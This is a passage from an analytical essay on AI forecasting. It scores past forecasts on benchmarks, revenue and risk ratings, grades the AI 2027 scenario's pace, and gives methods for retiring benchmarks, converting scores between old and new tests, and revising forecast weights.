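These were mostly people early in their AI careers who expected very capable AI soon. But those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 did no better than others in the group who expected it later.

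The forecasts missed for different reasons. On Cybench, some forecasters didn't extend the trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking tests, which was a mistake about reporting rather than capability. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was close to the test's practical ceiling. All the models that Epoch AI ran had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a score of 88% would have required one model to solve more problems than all of them combined.

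The median revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. Applying that growth to the correct starting figure gives about $22 billion, which removes some 40% of the shortfall. The rest of the shortfall arose because revenue grew faster than forecast, by a factor of almost 4.8 in a year.

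The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. Two of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, but the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The largest error was in doubting a real-world effect, that models could meaningfully help people with only basic training create a chemical, biological or nuclear threat.

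### Grading AI 2027

A scenario can be graded by how fast events unfold compared with its timeline. AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared its figures for 2025 with reality. A pace of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. Their overall grade in February 2026 was about 0.65. They have since added an estimate of about 0.75, based on preliminary data up to July.

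At 0.65, the scenario's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 0.75, the same arithmetic gives about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, while averaging by category gives 0.58 to 0.66. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer averaging by category because they are less uncertain about how much computing power there will be than about what it will produce. That method seems better, but they chose it after the results came in.

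The individual grades say more about what went wrong:

- SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, so the trend was too fast.
- The 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published chart, which contained an error. Forecasters should therefore archive the numbers behind a chart as well as the picture.
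- OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, a little above the predicted $18 billion.
- The speed-up of AI research was far behind, at 17% of the prediction according to Second Thoughts, which objects that the overall grade relies mainly on benchmarks and data centres.

The last miss matters most for the scenario, but it was mainly an error in the starting level. According to a reply under an AI Futures Project post, the project had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, before METR's study found that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. The estimate went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it in nine months, so AI's contribution is either changing very fast or hard to measure, and probably both.

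### Todd's comparison

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts expected somewhat slower progress, and the leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress. He says that anyone who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. But 18 months is three times as long as the leaders predicted, and they rarely give probabilities that anyone could score.

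His own record is easier to check. In August 2025 he forecast that the FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Among his formal forecasts, three outcomes fell within his intervals, and two forecasts were much too slow. If these were independent 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would do at least that badly about a quarter of the time, so the direction of the misses is more informative than their number.

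Todd gives two reasons for his forecast errors. He had assumed progress would be about halfway between the slower pace before 2024 and the faster pace since, but the faster pace continued. He also hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is roughly as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

In mathematics, forecasters also misjudged the link between tests and real achievements. Todd expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and making new discoveries than there turned out to be, and gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. The median forecast in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054. An AI seems to have solved one such problem in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof. Naam complains of the opposite error, that benchmarks exaggerate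 what AI can do at work, so forecasters shouldn't assume that the gap between test results and real-world achievements always has the same direction or size.

### Do the questions favour fast-moving tests?

Whether forecasters look too cautious probably depends to some extent on what is measured. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy published an older analysis of Metaculus forecasts, which found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Someone who reviewed only the benchmarks would have concluded that forecasters were too cautious about everything. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

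People write questions about new, hard tests, which have the most room for scores to rise and which developers are about to start training for. Timing adds another bias. Imagine ten milestones, each with a 50% chance of happening by 2030. If three have happened by 2026, every settled question has come true and the forecaster looks too cautious, because the other seven can't count as failures until 2030. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raises a related problem with a test of AI forecasters, which is that most of the questions resolved so far are short-range.

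The best protection is to choose questions with fixed deadlines before anyone knows the answers, and to reserve a fixed share of them for each of benchmarks, studies of real work, economic effects and harms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, which would produce a track record soon enough to help weight longer-range forecasts.

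The wording needs as much care as the selection. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra revisits her prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had decided the prediction was clearly wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous.

### When to retire a test

A test stops being useful for tracking the frontier when its margin of error is larger than the progress a forecaster expects before the next update. On a test with 300 questions, two models that score 95% and 97% are six questions apart. If the errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference is about three percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably tell the models apart.

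The forecaster should write this rule down in advance, because they may otherwise be tempted to drop whichever test makes the forecast look bad. A retired test can still track weaker models, and forecasts already made on it should be scored on it. If that is impossible, the forecaster should record the question as void. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in 2025, so nobody could score the survey's 40% forecast that persuasion's rating would rise.

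A measure can also need replacing while it is still rising. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added coding uplift and revenue, partly because they were unsure whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They kept the time horizon as one of three methods, so they can compare it with the new measures.

### Running old and new tests together

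Running the same models on both tests gives a conversion between the two scales, which the forecaster can use to carry old forecasts over to the new test. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| B | 2 hours | 2.3 hours |
| C | 4 hours | 5.3 hours |

Each doubling on the old test corresponds to 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecast of 16 hours on the old test, which is four doublings above one hour, therefore becomes 4.8 doublings, or about 28 hours, on the new test. If the best model then reaches 20 hours on the new test, it has fallen short of the forecast, even though 20 is more than the original 16, because 20 hours on the new test is only about 12 on the old one.

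The conversion is uncertain, especially here, because the tests have only three models in common and the conversion extends well beyond model C. The forecast's range should include this uncertainty. The forecaster should keep running both tests until several models have passed the level in the forecast, or until the old test can no longer distinguish between models.

### Which results should change the weights

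The pattern of errors shows which part of the forecast to revise:

| Pattern | Likely source | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Every forecast is off by about the same factor | Starting level | Correct the level and keep the growth rate |
| The error grows with time | Trend | Move weight between growth rates |
| The same models progress at different rates on the old and new tests | Measure | Re-estimate the conversion |
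| Benchmark forecasts are accurate but forecasts of real work aren't | Real-world gap | Move weight between gaps |

A test result should move weight between two curves only if they predicted different results. If both the fast and the slow curve predicted a score above 95%, a score of 98% is no reason to prefer either. It is best to write down each curve's prediction before the result arrives. METR (2025) tried something similar with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical test results. People who disagree about the future can use such predictions to find out which results would settle part of their dispute and which they would merely interpret differently.

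Forecasters should account for changes to the test separately from new results. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project cut its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. In the same update, it switched to METR's new task suite and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Recalculating the trend for the old models on the new suite before adding the new models shows how much of a change comes from the suite and how much from the new models.

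Several results from one model release should count as little more than one piece of evidence about the trend, because they aren't independent. A result from one company or domain should also affect forecasts for that company or domain more than forecasts for others. For example, METR's report on Anthropic is a good reason to give more weight to fast curves for AI research, but it gives little reason to change the real-world gap for accounting or laboratory biology.

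Finally, a forecaster can test whether revisions help by keeping an unchanged copy of the old forecast and comparing its CRPS with that of the revised one. If the old copy consistently scores better, the forecaster is probably reacting too strongly to each new result.
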